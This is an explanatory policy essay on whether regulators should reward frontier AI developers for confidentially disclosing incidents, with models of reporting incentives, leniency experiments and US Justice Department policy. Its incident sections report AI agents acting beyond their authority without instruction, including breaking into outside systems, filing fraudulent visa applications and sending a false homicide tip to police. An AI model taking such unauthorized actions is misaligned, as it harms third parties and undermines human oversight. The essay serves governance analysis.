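# Crediting Confidential Disclosures from AI Developers to Regulators

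## What a confidential disclosure is and why regulators depend on it

Prosecutors and regulators in many fields treat an organization more leniently if it reports its own failures. A company that finds bribes in its accounts, or learns that its managers have been fixing prices, can report this before the authority contacts it and hope for a smaller fine or no charge. The authority accepts the bargain because the company knows things that an investigator would find slowly or never. Since the summer of 2026, the question of whether to offer similar leniency has come up for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their systems have acted on other people's computers without instruction, and in several cases the people affected learned of it only from the developer.

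A confidential disclosure is information that an organization gives an authority about its own conduct or systems on the understanding that the authority will not publish it. Credit is any benefit the authority gives in return, such as a smaller fine, a decision not to prosecute or lighter supervision.

### Disclosure, whistleblowing, publication and mandatory reports

Whistleblowing occurs when an employee takes documents to a regulator without the employer's consent. The regulator may learn the same facts, but the organization did not choose to disclose them, so there is nothing to reward it for. Publication gives the facts to everybody, including competitors and anyone with grounds to sue. A mandatory report goes to an authority and may well stay confidential, but the law requires it, and credit matters most when the organization has a choice.

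Recent US guidance keeps these channels separate. On October 16, 2026, three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while developers train and test AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they ask developers to make any reports the law requires, to voluntarily share information about incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible. The voluntary sharing comes closest to a confidential disclosure, but it is one only if the agencies commit to not publishing what they receive.

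Developers often disclose the same event through more than one channel. In October 2026 Anthropic notified the government agencies whose websites its models had misused, briefed the White House, and published a report that didn't name the agencies. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the company said some of the affected parties had asked not to be named. Australian officials had wanted something similar a few weeks earlier, after OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. In these cases the recipients had their own reasons to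 want confidentiality, which is usually thought of as a concession to the organization that discloses.

### Four kinds of information

A frontier developer might disclose four kinds of things: evidence that it broke a law, an incident, a near miss, and a test result showing a dangerous capability.

A confidential disclosure may contain evidence that the developer broke a law. No single US federal statute is aimed at frontier developers, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026, but general laws apply to them. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The Justice Department could bring fraud, securities or computer-crime charges by arguing that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit the act. Ordinary credit fits this kind of information best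 because the authority can reduce a penalty it has the power to impose.

An **incident** is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. The October guidance uses a narrower term, "super intelligence control incident" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI). It covers significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that define the task or preserve human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists some of the agencies' examples from outside computer security, including unauthorized financial transactions and unauthorized messages to outside parties. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the federal term excludes cases where an outsider tricks a model into doing damage, though these are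 still incidents in the broader sense. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that an event can be a control incident even if it affects no one beyond the developer.

**A near miss** is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The federal definition requires a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a possible example. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. If no one got dangerous help that way, the lapse was a near miss in the general sense. It would probably not meet the federal definition,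 because a person misusing the model would have been instructing it.

**A test result showing a dangerous capability.** This kind of disclosure concerns something that has happened only in an evaluation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, were more open to misuse in certain computer-use settings, and had knowingly given small amounts of support to efforts toward chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). That result shows how readily the models helped, not how useful their help would have been, but a regulator would want to know either. Anthropic chose to publish it, but a developer in the United States could often lawfully keep such a result private. The Reuters explainer found no clear duty to disclose alarming test behavior publicly where there is no data breach, investor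 impact, consumer harm or sector-specific rule.

Only evidence of a broken law carries a penalty by itself. The same event can belong to more than one kind. When Anthropic's models sent applications through a State Department visa form, the White House called it "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, a phrase that describes an offense. But to convict the company, a prosecutor would still have to prove something about the company, such as recklessness, which the incident alone does not prove.

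An authority cannot reduce a fine that it had no power to impose, so for the other kinds of information it must offer some other form of credit. The disclosure can also create a legal risk where there was little before. Hoefer observes that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use. Even a near miss may look like an ignored warning if the same fault later causes harm.

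### The disclosures of 2026

Four episodes have dates for the event, the developer's discovery of it and at least some of the notices that followed. OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026) covers the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the date OpenAI went public. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI also notified EU authorities, but doesn't give the day. For Anthropic's cases, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) includes the Philadelphia police's date for the false tip, and TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report drawing on the US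 press, includes the State Department's account of the visa applications.

| Episode | Date of the event (2026) | Developer found it | Whom it told, and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | The public, July 21; EU authorities, no date given | OpenAI's technical report; Anthropic; GovAI |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal | June 19, Australian time | By August 12 | Services Australia, September 10 | Information Age |
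| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | State Department, October 8; White House, October 9 | TVN24; NDTV Profit |
| Anthropic model sends a false homicide tip | July 18 | September 28 | Philadelphia police, October 7 | Hindustan Times |

Hugging Face is the exception among the four. It disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The others had little chance of recognizing what had happened. The Philadelphia police had the false tip from July onward, but their website had flagged it as spam and no investigator saw it. The State Department never processed the visa applications because they were incomplete. Services Australia operates a round-the-clock security operations center, but the documents show its inquiry starting only with OpenAI's email.

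In two of these cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Of the 81 days between the police tip in Philadelphia and the notice, 72 had passed when Anthropic found the tip. For the Medicare breach in Australia, about 54 of 83 days had passed when OpenAI found it. A reward for prompt reporting can directly shorten only the remaining time, which was nine days in Philadelphia and about four weeks in Australia. To shorten the time before discovery, a developer has to search for incidents, and the search can be very large. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four evaluations in which its models had reached outside systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*,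 and one of the four dated from January but was found only in August. Regulators do not hold those transcripts, so they depend on the developer to search as well as to report.

OpenAI's four-week delay in Australia is harder to excuse. The company had the breach on record by August 12, but it eventually reported it in a 2:42 a.m. email to an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he conceded it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. Not all of the delay was OpenAI's, though, and a disclosure does an authority little good if the person who receives it cannot tell what it is. Services Australia confirmed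 the vulnerability on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it only on September 19, nine days after the email.

### How much authorities could learn without the developers

Regulators do not depend entirely on confidential disclosures. GovAI found that the public had learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, as well as from the developers' own announcements. It took this as a sign of important gaps in several jurisdictions' existing reporting laws. California officials, for example, said that the Hugging Face attack fell below their state's threshold for a mandatory report. Outside researchers have identified further incidents that they attribute to agents linked to OpenAI.

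Outsiders can find only incidents that leave a trace outside the developer. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and put the true number of incidents above 80. He wrote that about half reached an outside party. This is one vendor's tally, and the larger number deserves caution, but if the proportion is roughly right, many incidents have no outside victim who could report them.

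The best public lists have the same weakness. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, draws 21 incidents from Anthropic's published model documentation and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in an assessment that METR ran in February and March 2026 shared another two anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to catch. Asking directly does not always help either. Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic on August 10 whether anyone at the company or its evaluation partner, Irregular, had noticed anomalous activity before July 23. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, so the office repeated it in a follow-up letter.

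Authorities depend on developers most for the information that developers are penalized least for withholding. A crime may have a victim, a witness or a paper trail that a court can order a company to produce, and an incident sometimes has a victim. But the only record of a near miss or an alarming test result is usually held by the company or a contractor it has hired. The company faces no fine for staying quiet, so an authority has no fine it can offer to reduce in exchange for disclosure.

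### What a scheme has to settle

A developer will first ask whether reporting is in its interest. The Super Intelligence Force, the new White House unit for AI policy, responded to Anthropic's October notice with a public statement demanding full transparency and redress for those affected and warning that it would not tolerate late reports. According to TVN24, the statement included no penalty for companies that fail to report.

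The Medicare case raises the remaining questions. The first is which disclosures qualify. OpenAI came forward before the Australian government knew about the breach, but about four weeks after its own staff had recorded it. The second is who may see the information. The government discussed the matter privately in September, but in November the minister tabled almost 100 pages of the correspondence in parliament at a senator's request. The third is how to judge the seriousness of a disclosure. Services Australia rated this one low in impact and advised its minister that it had no regulatory implications, but by the end of the following month a government task force was looking into OpenAI. The fourth is how anyone can check the developer's account. Services Australia could check its own logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described, but when an incident never leaves the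 developer's systems, only the developer has logs of it.

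## How credit changes the decision to report

A company that discovers its own violation can report it or stay silent. Reporting guarantees a loss, while silence leads to a larger one only if the authority finds out. Credit reduces the loss from reporting until the company prefers to report. How much credit this takes depends on how likely the authority is to find the violation without help, and on how much reporting would harm the company beyond the authority's penalty.

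### The reporting inequality

Let F be the fine for the violation and L the follow-on losses, which are the company's other costs from exposure, such as private lawsuits, lost customers and action by other authorities. Let p be the probability that the authority discovers and proves the violation without the company's help. A company that stays silent then loses p(F + L) on average.

If the company reports, credit cuts the fine by a share d, so the company pays (1 − d)F. Some of the follow-on losses may still reach it, for example if the report leaks or the authority has to tell the victims. Let s be the share that does. With s = 1, confidentiality spares the company nothing, and with s = 0 it prevents follow-on losses entirely. A company that compares average costs will report if

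(1 − d)F + sL ≤ p(F + L)

Rearranging this gives the smallest discount that makes a report worthwhile:

d = 1 − p + (s − p)L/F

Suppose the fine is $100 million, follow-on losses would be $10 million, and the authority has a 20 percent chance of finding the violation. Silence costs the company 0.2 × $110 million, or $22 million on average. If reporting brings the full $10 million of follow-on losses, the company can accept a remaining fine of up to $12 million, so the discount must be at least 88 percent. If confidentiality prevents those losses, the remaining fine can be $22 million, and a 78 percent discount is enough. Doubling the chance of detection to 40 percent lowers the required discount more than confidentiality does. Silence then costs $44 million on average, so a 66 percent discount is enough even if reporting brings the full follow-on losses.

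The table extends the example to other chances of detection and to a company with much more to lose from exposure. Each cell gives the smallest discount on a $100 million fine that makes reporting worthwhile.

| Chance of detection | L = $10m, no confidentiality | L = $10m, full confidentiality | L = $100m, no confidentiality | L = $100m, full confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 89% | No discount is enough | 80% |
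| 20% | 88% | 78% | No discount is enough | 60% |
| 40% | 66% | 56% | No discount is enough | 20% |
| 80% | 22% | 12% | 40% | No discount needed |

Detection, confidentiality and credit can therefore substitute for one another, but at very different rates. If follow-on losses are $10 million, raising the chance of detection by ten percentage points lowers the necessary discount by 11 points, while sparing the company a tenth of those losses lowers it by one point. If follow-on losses are $100 million, the same changes lower the discount by 20 points and ten points. A promise of confidentiality therefore matters much more to a company that mainly fears losing customers or being sued than to one that mainly fears the fine.

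This substitution has a limit, because an authority cannot waive more than the whole fine. At a 20 percent chance of detection and with no confidentiality, a complete waiver stops being enough once follow-on losses pass $25 million. Above that level, the company will report only if detection or confidentiality improves. Much the same is true when there is no fine, as with most near misses at AI developers. F then drops out and the condition becomes s ≤ p, so the company reports only if confidentiality reduces its follow-on losses to what it could expect to suffer by staying silent. The value of other credit, such as lighter supervision, would be subtracted from the left-hand side.

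### What reporting costs and how likely detection is

The inequality leaves out the cost of preparing a report, which can be very large. The law firm Steptoe raised this in an article about the US Justice Department's first department-wide self-disclosure policy, issued in March 2026. Citing a Stanford Law School database, the firm put the average cost of a publicly disclosed foreign-bribery investigation at about $62 million before any penalty, or nearly $1.6 million a month for 39 months. Suppose a company would have to pay for an investigation whether it reported or got caught. In the example with $10 million of follow-on losses and no confidentiality, an investigation costing $10 million raises the necessary discount from 88 to 96 percent. If the investigation cost $62 million, even a full discount would not be enough.

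That average deserves caution because it comes from cases that became public, which probably cost more than most, and because Steptoe earns fees from companies that face this decision. A company that would have investigated anyway has also already spent the money by the time it decides whether to report, so the cost no longer affects its choice.

The chance of detection varies widely between fields. Steptoe considers it close to certain for systematic false billing of US public health insurance, because the government holds a record of every claim and pays whistleblowers a share of what it recovers. Bribery of foreign officials is much harder to detect because the witnesses and documents are abroad. About 41 percent of the companies in US foreign-bribery cases reported themselves. Violations of sanctions and export controls fall in between, since banks must report many suspicious payments.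 The firm also expects AI tools to make old misconduct more likely to be detected, because the payment and trade records they would search already exist. For a company deciding today whether to report, p is the chance of discovery over all the years in which the authority could still act, so an expected improvement in detection already raises p.

Companies also have to allow for not getting the credit, because prosecutors decide case by case whether a company has done enough to earn it. If a company expects a four-in-five chance of a full waiver and otherwise no discount, the offer is worth an 80 percent discount on average, less than the 88 percent it needs. A 75 percent discount, the largest that Steptoe lists short of dropping the case, would also be too small, even with full confidentiality.

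### How much credit is too much

An authority could get more reports by offering more credit, but companies decide whether to break a rule partly by what it will cost them, and credit lowers that cost. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how far an authority can go before leniency encourages violations, leaving aside follow-on losses. In their model, people differ in the benefit b they would get from a harmful act. The authority examines each person with probability p, at a cost of c per examination, and imposes a fine F on anyone it finds has committed the act. Without self-reporting, people commit the act if b is at least pF, their expected fine.

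Suppose the authority charges a smaller fine, r, to anyone who reports a violation, and does not examine them. Violators report if r is no more than the expected fine for staying silent, pF. People commit the act if their benefit, b, is at least the lower of r and pF. If the authority sets r equal to pF, the same people commit the act as before, but the authority no longer spends anything on examining those who report. With a fine of $100 million and a 20 percent chance of detection, it can charge a reporting company $20 million, a discount of 80 percent. With or without the scheme, the company will commit a violation worth $25 million to it but not one worth $15 million.

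If the authority charges less than pF, deterrence weakens. At a charge of $5 million, the violation worth $15 million becomes profitable, because the company can plan from the start to commit it, report it and keep $10 million. The authority gets no extra reports, because in the model every violator already reports when the charge is $20 million.

The same reasoning applies when reporting leads to follow-on losses, but the numbers change. In the earlier example, a silent company expects to lose $22 million, so a company that reports should also lose $22 million in total. Without confidentiality, an 88 percent discount achieves this because the company pays a $12 million fine and suffers $10 million in follow-on losses. If the authority then promises full confidentiality and keeps the same discount, violating and reporting costs only $12 million. To preserve deterrence, the authority would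 have to lower the discount to 78 percent. An authority that doesn't count confidentiality as part of the reward for reporting will set the discount too high.

A single published discount cannot suit every company, because companies face different odds of detection. If a regulator offers an 88 percent discount without confidentiality, a company with a 10 percent chance of detection stays silent because it needs 99 percent. A company with a 40 percent chance would have reported for 66 percent. Under the 88 percent offer, it loses $22 million by reporting, compared with an expected $44 million by staying silent. The offer therefore fails to draw reports of the violations that are hardest to find, and is larger than necessary for the easier ones. Kaplow and Shavell list low odds of detection as one reason some people do not report even under a sensible scheme. Others underestimate their chances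 of getting caught or do not know that they have broken a rule. For example, a firm may be unaware that one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance.

The authority can roughly tell cases apart by when a developer reports. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the reduction for confessing should be large when the police have little evidence and small when they already have a lot. In the example, once investigators' evidence makes a penalty 80 percent likely, a 22 percent discount is enough.

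Their extensions of the model allow for failed examinations and for the cost of collecting payments. If investigators miss the violation in a quarter of their examinations of violators, the expected fine drops from $20 million to $15 million, and the charge for reporting has to drop with it. The same applies to an authority that lacks the skill to check the reports it receives, because companies know it would probably also miss what they hide. If an examination costs c, collecting a payment costs k, and the chance of detection is p, the authority saves pc − (1 − p)k for each violator who reports. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the scheme saves money only if an examination costs more than four times as much as collecting a payment, which is a reason not to invite reports of trivial violations.

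The strict limit on credit also assumes that the harm is done by the time the report arrives. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early notice of a toxic spill may help to limit its effects. A company counts only the harm it would have to pay for, so it undervalues the warning. An authority might reasonably give extra credit, and accept somewhat weaker deterrence, to hear about such a problem in time. OpenAI's notice about the Medicare statistics portal was valuable in this way because the vulnerability was still live. A report about a violation that ended years ago, with nothing left to repair, does not justify the extra credit.

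In *Cooperation's Cost*, Baer names two opposing effects of giving shorter sentences to individual defendants who help US prosecutors convict other people. Their help lets prosecutors catch more offenders, which discourages crime (the detection effect). But people who expect to make a deal if caught also expect a lighter sentence, which encourages crime (the sanction effect). If a program raises the chance of punishment from 20 to 30 percent but leads offenders to expect a fine of $50 million instead of $100 million, the expected penalty falls from $20 million to $15 million, and the program increases crime.

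According to Baer, the sanction effect grows when prosecutors make too many deals, make them too generous, or let defendants become too optimistic about getting one. In 2008, 13.5 percent of defendants sentenced in US federal courts were cooperators, and in many districts the share was well above 20 percent. Raising the basic penalty to compensate widens the gap in punishment between defendants who cooperate and those who don't, which gives defendants more reason to lie to get a deal.

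She writes about individuals and sets companies aside as a different problem. A cooperating defendant gives prosecutors evidence against people who would never have come forward, so each deal can raise the odds that many others are caught. A company that reports only its own failure raises those odds indirectly at best, by leaving investigators more time to examine everyone else. An overly generous discount for the company is therefore harder to justify by its effect on detection.

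### Companies that look for their own failures

The discussion so far assumes that the company already knows about its violation. At AI developers, much of the delay can come before the company knows, as it did with the false homicide tip in Philadelphia. A company decides whether to search for violations before it decides whether to report them, and searching can hurt it because an internal investigation produces files and witnesses that an outside investigator may later find.

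Baer credits this point to a 1994 article by Jennifer Arlen, a scholar of corporate crime. If the law holds a company responsible for its employees' crimes whatever precautions it took, then a company that polices its staff is more likely to be punished for the crimes it detects but fails to prevent. In later work, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed reducing the liability of companies that try to prevent crimes and report them.

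A numerical example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its records contain a violation like the one above, and a search would cost $500,000. If nobody looks, the authority has a 20 percent chance of finding the violation. If the company looks and finds it, the resulting files raise that chance to 50 percent. Without any credit:

- A company that does not search expects to lose $2.2 million (10 percent of $22 million).
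- A company that searches and then keeps quiet expects to lose $6 million: the $500,000 for the search plus 10 percent of $55 million.

Once the company has found a violation, a 55 percent discount is enough to make it report, even with no confidentiality, because staying silent has become risky. But searching and reporting also costs $6 million on average, so the discount would have to reach 93 percent to make the search worthwhile. Below that, the company is better off not knowing whether it has a violation. An authority that looks only at companies with something to report could conclude that a 55 percent discount works well, while other companies decline to search.

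Real companies have other reasons to search, such as fixing a product before it fails again, so the gap is smaller than in the example. An authority can also narrow the gap without a 93 percent discount, by giving credit for the search itself or by penalizing a company that should have searched and didn't.

### The race inside a cartel

The best-studied form of credit is leniency for cartels, groups of competitors who secretly agree to fix prices. Typically, the first member to report escapes its fine and the others pay theirs, so each member has to worry about its partners as well as the authority. Suppose the authority has a 20 percent chance of finding the cartel and there is a 50 percent chance that a partner reports it. If the two are independent, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. With $10 million of follow-on losses and no confidentiality, the necessary discount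 then falls from 88 to 44 percent. The partner faces the same calculation, so each member's fear gives the other more reason to report first.

Motta and Polo started the theoretical work on leniency in 2003. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reviews these models and reports that leniency for members who report before an investigation opens can deter cartels very effectively, but that members can also misuse it by threatening to report a partner who breaks the price agreement. Spagnolo added in 2004 that leniency can deter a cartel even when both members would profit from keeping to the agreement, because neither can be sure that the other will.

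Unlike a cartel member, a developer whose AI system caused an incident has no partner who can escape a fine by reporting first. An employee, contractor or outside evaluator who knows what happened may still report it, and the Justice Department has expanded a program that pays whistleblowers for information about certain corporate crimes. Such people raise p, but most of them face no fine themselves, so they and the developer do not make each other more afraid of being reported, as cartel members do.

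### Evidence from real and simulated cartels

Researchers struggle to measure whether leniency deters cartels because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) used a model of how cartels form, survive and get caught to study the 1993 revision of the US leniency program. If the revision helped the authorities find cartels, discoveries should have risen soon afterwards. If it also deterred new cartels, discoveries should later have fallen, because fewer cartels were left to find. Miller applied the model to all US cartel indictments and similar filings over 20 years and found a pattern consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

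This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The method relies on inferring hidden cartels from discovered ones, and it can be used only to assess a policy that a government has tried. It also does not measure prices, which cartel enforcement is supposed to lower. Evidence from Europe is less favorable. A 2009 study by Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the EU introduced its leniency program in 1996.

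In a laboratory, researchers can observe every cartel, including those that nobody reports. Bigoni and colleagues had 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome play as firms in anonymous pairs. In each round, the two could form a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices, and then each chose a price from 0 to 12. Each earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9, the best joint price. A player who promised 9 but charged 7 earned 296, while the partner earned 20. Players could report the cartel secretly, before the partner saw what they had charged, or openly afterwards.

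The researchers compared four main sets of rules and ran three variants to test side questions. Each participant played under only one set. One main set had no enforcement. In the other three, the authority had a 10 percent chance per round of detecting an unreported cartel and fining each member 200 points. Under the fine-only rules, a player who reported still paid the full fine. Under leniency, a player who reported alone paid nothing, and if both reported, each paid half. The reward rules also gave a sole reporter a payment equal to the partner's fine.

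| Rules | Pairs in a cartel, average per round | Chance per round that a member reports a cartel | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 96% | Not possible | 4.9 |
| Fine only | 58% | 9% | 5.3 |
| Fine and leniency | 26% | 51% | 4.8 |
| Fine, leniency and reward | 23% | 94% | 4.0 |

Leniency cut the number of cartels by more than half compared with fines alone. Of the players who undercut their partner under leniency, 70 percent secretly reported the cartel at the same time, compared with almost none under fines alone. But average prices were no lower than without enforcement, because the surviving cartels charged more. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that players in these cartels kept to their agreements because a betrayal combined with a report led to a long price war. Only the rewards brought average prices significantly below the level without enforcement.

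Leniency made reporting far more common, but consumers would have paid about the same as with no enforcement, so a count of reports alone would have overstated its success. A regulator of AI developers could make a similar mistake by judging a scheme on the number of disclosures. More disclosures may mean that developers are hiding less, or that they are having more incidents.

*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) reports a second experiment, which examined why leniency deters cartels. It used the same price game, in which each pair had an 85 percent chance of continuing after every round. The researchers calculated how sure a player must be that the partner will keep to the agreement before joining a cartel makes sense. If a cheater charges 7 after agreeing on 9, by their formula the player needs to be about 31 percent sure when there is no enforcement.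 With a fine of 1,000 points and leniency, this rises to about 66 percent, even if the authority never detects a cartel on its own, because a player who trusts the wrong partner can now also lose the whole fine.

The researchers tested this with 256 students in Rome, varying both the fine and the chance of detection. When the fine was 1,000 points, leniency was available and the authority had no chance of detecting a cartel, the share of decisions in favor of starting one fell by nearly 50 percentage points compared with no enforcement. About half of that drop also occurred with the same fine but no leniency, although players there had no financial reason to report. Bigoni and colleagues suspect that some players held back because they had read in the instructions that cartels were illegal. The remaining 25.8 points are therefore a better estimate of leniency's effect than the full drop.

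They then raised the authority's chance of detection from zero to 2 percent. The share of decisions in favor of a cartel fell by a further 16 points without leniency, but by only 2.9 points with it, which was not statistically significant. However, the rate at which both players agreed and formed a cartel under leniency did fall significantly, from 9.1 to 4 percent. So detection by the authority still had some effect under leniency, but most of the deterrence came from fear of the partner.

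The size of the fine also mattered, even when the average penalty was the same. A 2 percent chance of a 1,000-point fine and a 10 percent chance of a 200-point fine both average 20 points a round for a cartel member. With leniency, moving to the smaller fine raised the share of decisions in favor of a cartel by 9.3 percentage points, since a member whose partner reported the cartel faced a smaller loss.

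Both experiments used students in place of companies with lawyers and compliance departments, limited every cartel to two members, and set fines that did not grow with the cartel's profits. These simplifications affect the size of the results more than the basic finding, which agrees with the theory that leniency deters cartels largely by making partners afraid of each other.

A developer acting alone has no partner who might report first. If nobody has any chance of finding its violation, the right-hand side of the reporting inequality is zero, and no discount will persuade it to make a report that carries any follow-on losses. The deterrence that leniency achieved in Rome without any detection would disappear. Companies that report their own environmental violations are a closer comparison than cartels, because they too usually have no partner who might report first. For AI developers,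 most of the pressure that cartel members put on each other would have to come from the authority's inspections or from people inside the company who are willing to talk.

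## Which disclosures count as voluntary and how much credit they earn

If an authority gave credit to every company that disclosed misconduct, much of the credit would go to companies that investigators were about to catch anyway. Most schemes therefore keep their best terms for voluntary disclosures, those a company makes when the law doesn't require it to and before the authority knows, or is about to find out, what happened. In *The Disclosure Calculus*, Andrews, Lew and colleagues (2026) consider the US Justice Department's rules the most developed of any country's. On March 10, 2026, the department replaced the separate policies of its divisions and regional offices with one that covers all corporate crime except antitrust violations.

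### The Justice Department's test

Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases* (2026) lists six conditions for a voluntary disclosure:

- The company makes it in good faith.
- It goes to the appropriate component of the Department.
- The Department did not already know about the misconduct.
- The company had no existing obligation to disclose the misconduct to the Department.
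- No disclosure or government investigation was imminent.
- The company reports within a "reasonably prompt" time after learning of the misconduct.

The policy does not define "appropriate component", though Parker Poe (2026) thinks the FBI or a local US Attorney's office would probably qualify. A company that picks the wrong office in good faith keeps its credit if another office takes over the case.

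Besides disclosing misconduct, the company must cooperate fully and remediate, which means fixing the causes. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, the May 2025 version on which the Department based the new policy, sets out both duties. To cooperate, the company must hand over every relevant fact that is not legally privileged, including who was involved, however senior. It must also pass on new findings as its own investigation proceeds and point prosecutors to evidence that other people hold. It does not have to give up the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice. To remediate, it must analyze the root cause, discipline those responsible and run an effective compliance program.

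### Three outcomes

Unless there are aggravating circumstances, a company that meets all these requirements gets a declination, which is a decision not to bring charges. It pays no fine, but it must give up its profits from the crime (disgorgement) and compensate victims. The Department publishes its declinations.

According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases “First-Ever” Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), a company that fully cooperates and remediates still gets a non-prosecution agreement if it missed the declination only because its good-faith report did not count as voluntary or because aggravating factors called for a criminal resolution. In this agreement, prosecutors promise not to charge the company if it meets stated conditions. The agreement lasts less than three years and does not require an outside compliance monitor. The fine is 50 to 75 percent below the low end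 of the range in the US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when they set punishments. Prosecutors can withhold the agreement if the aggravating factors are particularly egregious or there are several of them.

In all other cases, prosecutors decide the form of the resolution and the size of the fine, which they can reduce by at most 50 percent. Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy with Broader Reach* (2026) adds that they presumptively start from the low end of the range if the company has fully cooperated and remediated.

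The aggravating circumstances are the seriousness of the offense, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was within the company, the severity of the harm, and the company's criminal record. Prosecutors may still decline to charge after weighing these against the company's conduct since. Under the Department's first pilot program, such factors could keep a company from getting a declination even if it reported its own misconduct. General Cable, a cable maker, reported its foreign bribery on time, cooperated and remediated, but in 2016 it received a non-prosecution agreement with a 50 percent penalty reduction instead. Senior executives had knowingly failed to control payments to third parties, which led to illegal payments in at least five countries over ten years and more than $50 million in profits.

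Executive involvement is not an aggravating circumstance in the 2026 policy. A company can therefore report early without losing the declination merely because its senior managers turn out to be involved. General Cable's misconduct might still count as widespread, though. The rule on past offenses has become stricter. In 2025, prosecutors counted only a criminal case from the previous five years that involved similar misconduct by the same entity. They now count any criminal case from the previous five years, and a similar one of any age. A company that settled a bribery case in 2012 and finds new bribery today has an aggravating factor that it would not have had a year earlier.

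### Four hard cases

Under the policy, a disclosure is not voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it to the Justice Department. For example, a company whose earlier settlement obliges it to tell prosecutors about any new crime cannot make a voluntary disclosure of that crime. On this wording, a duty to tell someone else, such as California's rule on reporting serious AI incidents, does not by itself disqualify a company. It can do so indirectly, because once another authority has the facts, prosecutors may be about to learn them too. The company would be safer telling the Department first, or at the same time.

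The company with the earlier settlement may still get the non-prosecution agreement because it reported in good faith. Its record could be a second obstacle, but Jones Day reads the policy as covering companies that face both obstacles.

The Department of Justice (2019) ruled out credit in export-control and sanctions cases for companies that told a regulator about potentially willful violations but not the Department. The 2026 policy is slightly less strict. Disclosures made only to regulators or to state and local governments "generally do not qualify", but DLA Piper (2026) notes that good-faith ones may, at the Department's discretion. Prosecutors can also count them toward cooperation and remediation. Companies cannot safely rely on this exception. Akin Gump's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* advises that in criminal matters a report to an export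 or sanctions regulator does not replace one to the Department.

A company that told only its regulator may also miss the middle outcome, because the 50 to 75 percent reduction is for companies that reported in good faith to the Department. Its reduction could then be capped at 50 percent, the same as for a company that told nobody. An AI developer that shares an incident with NIST and the NSA, as the October 2026 guidance invites it to do, has not reported it to a prosecutor, so it needs to make a separate report if the incident might involve a crime.

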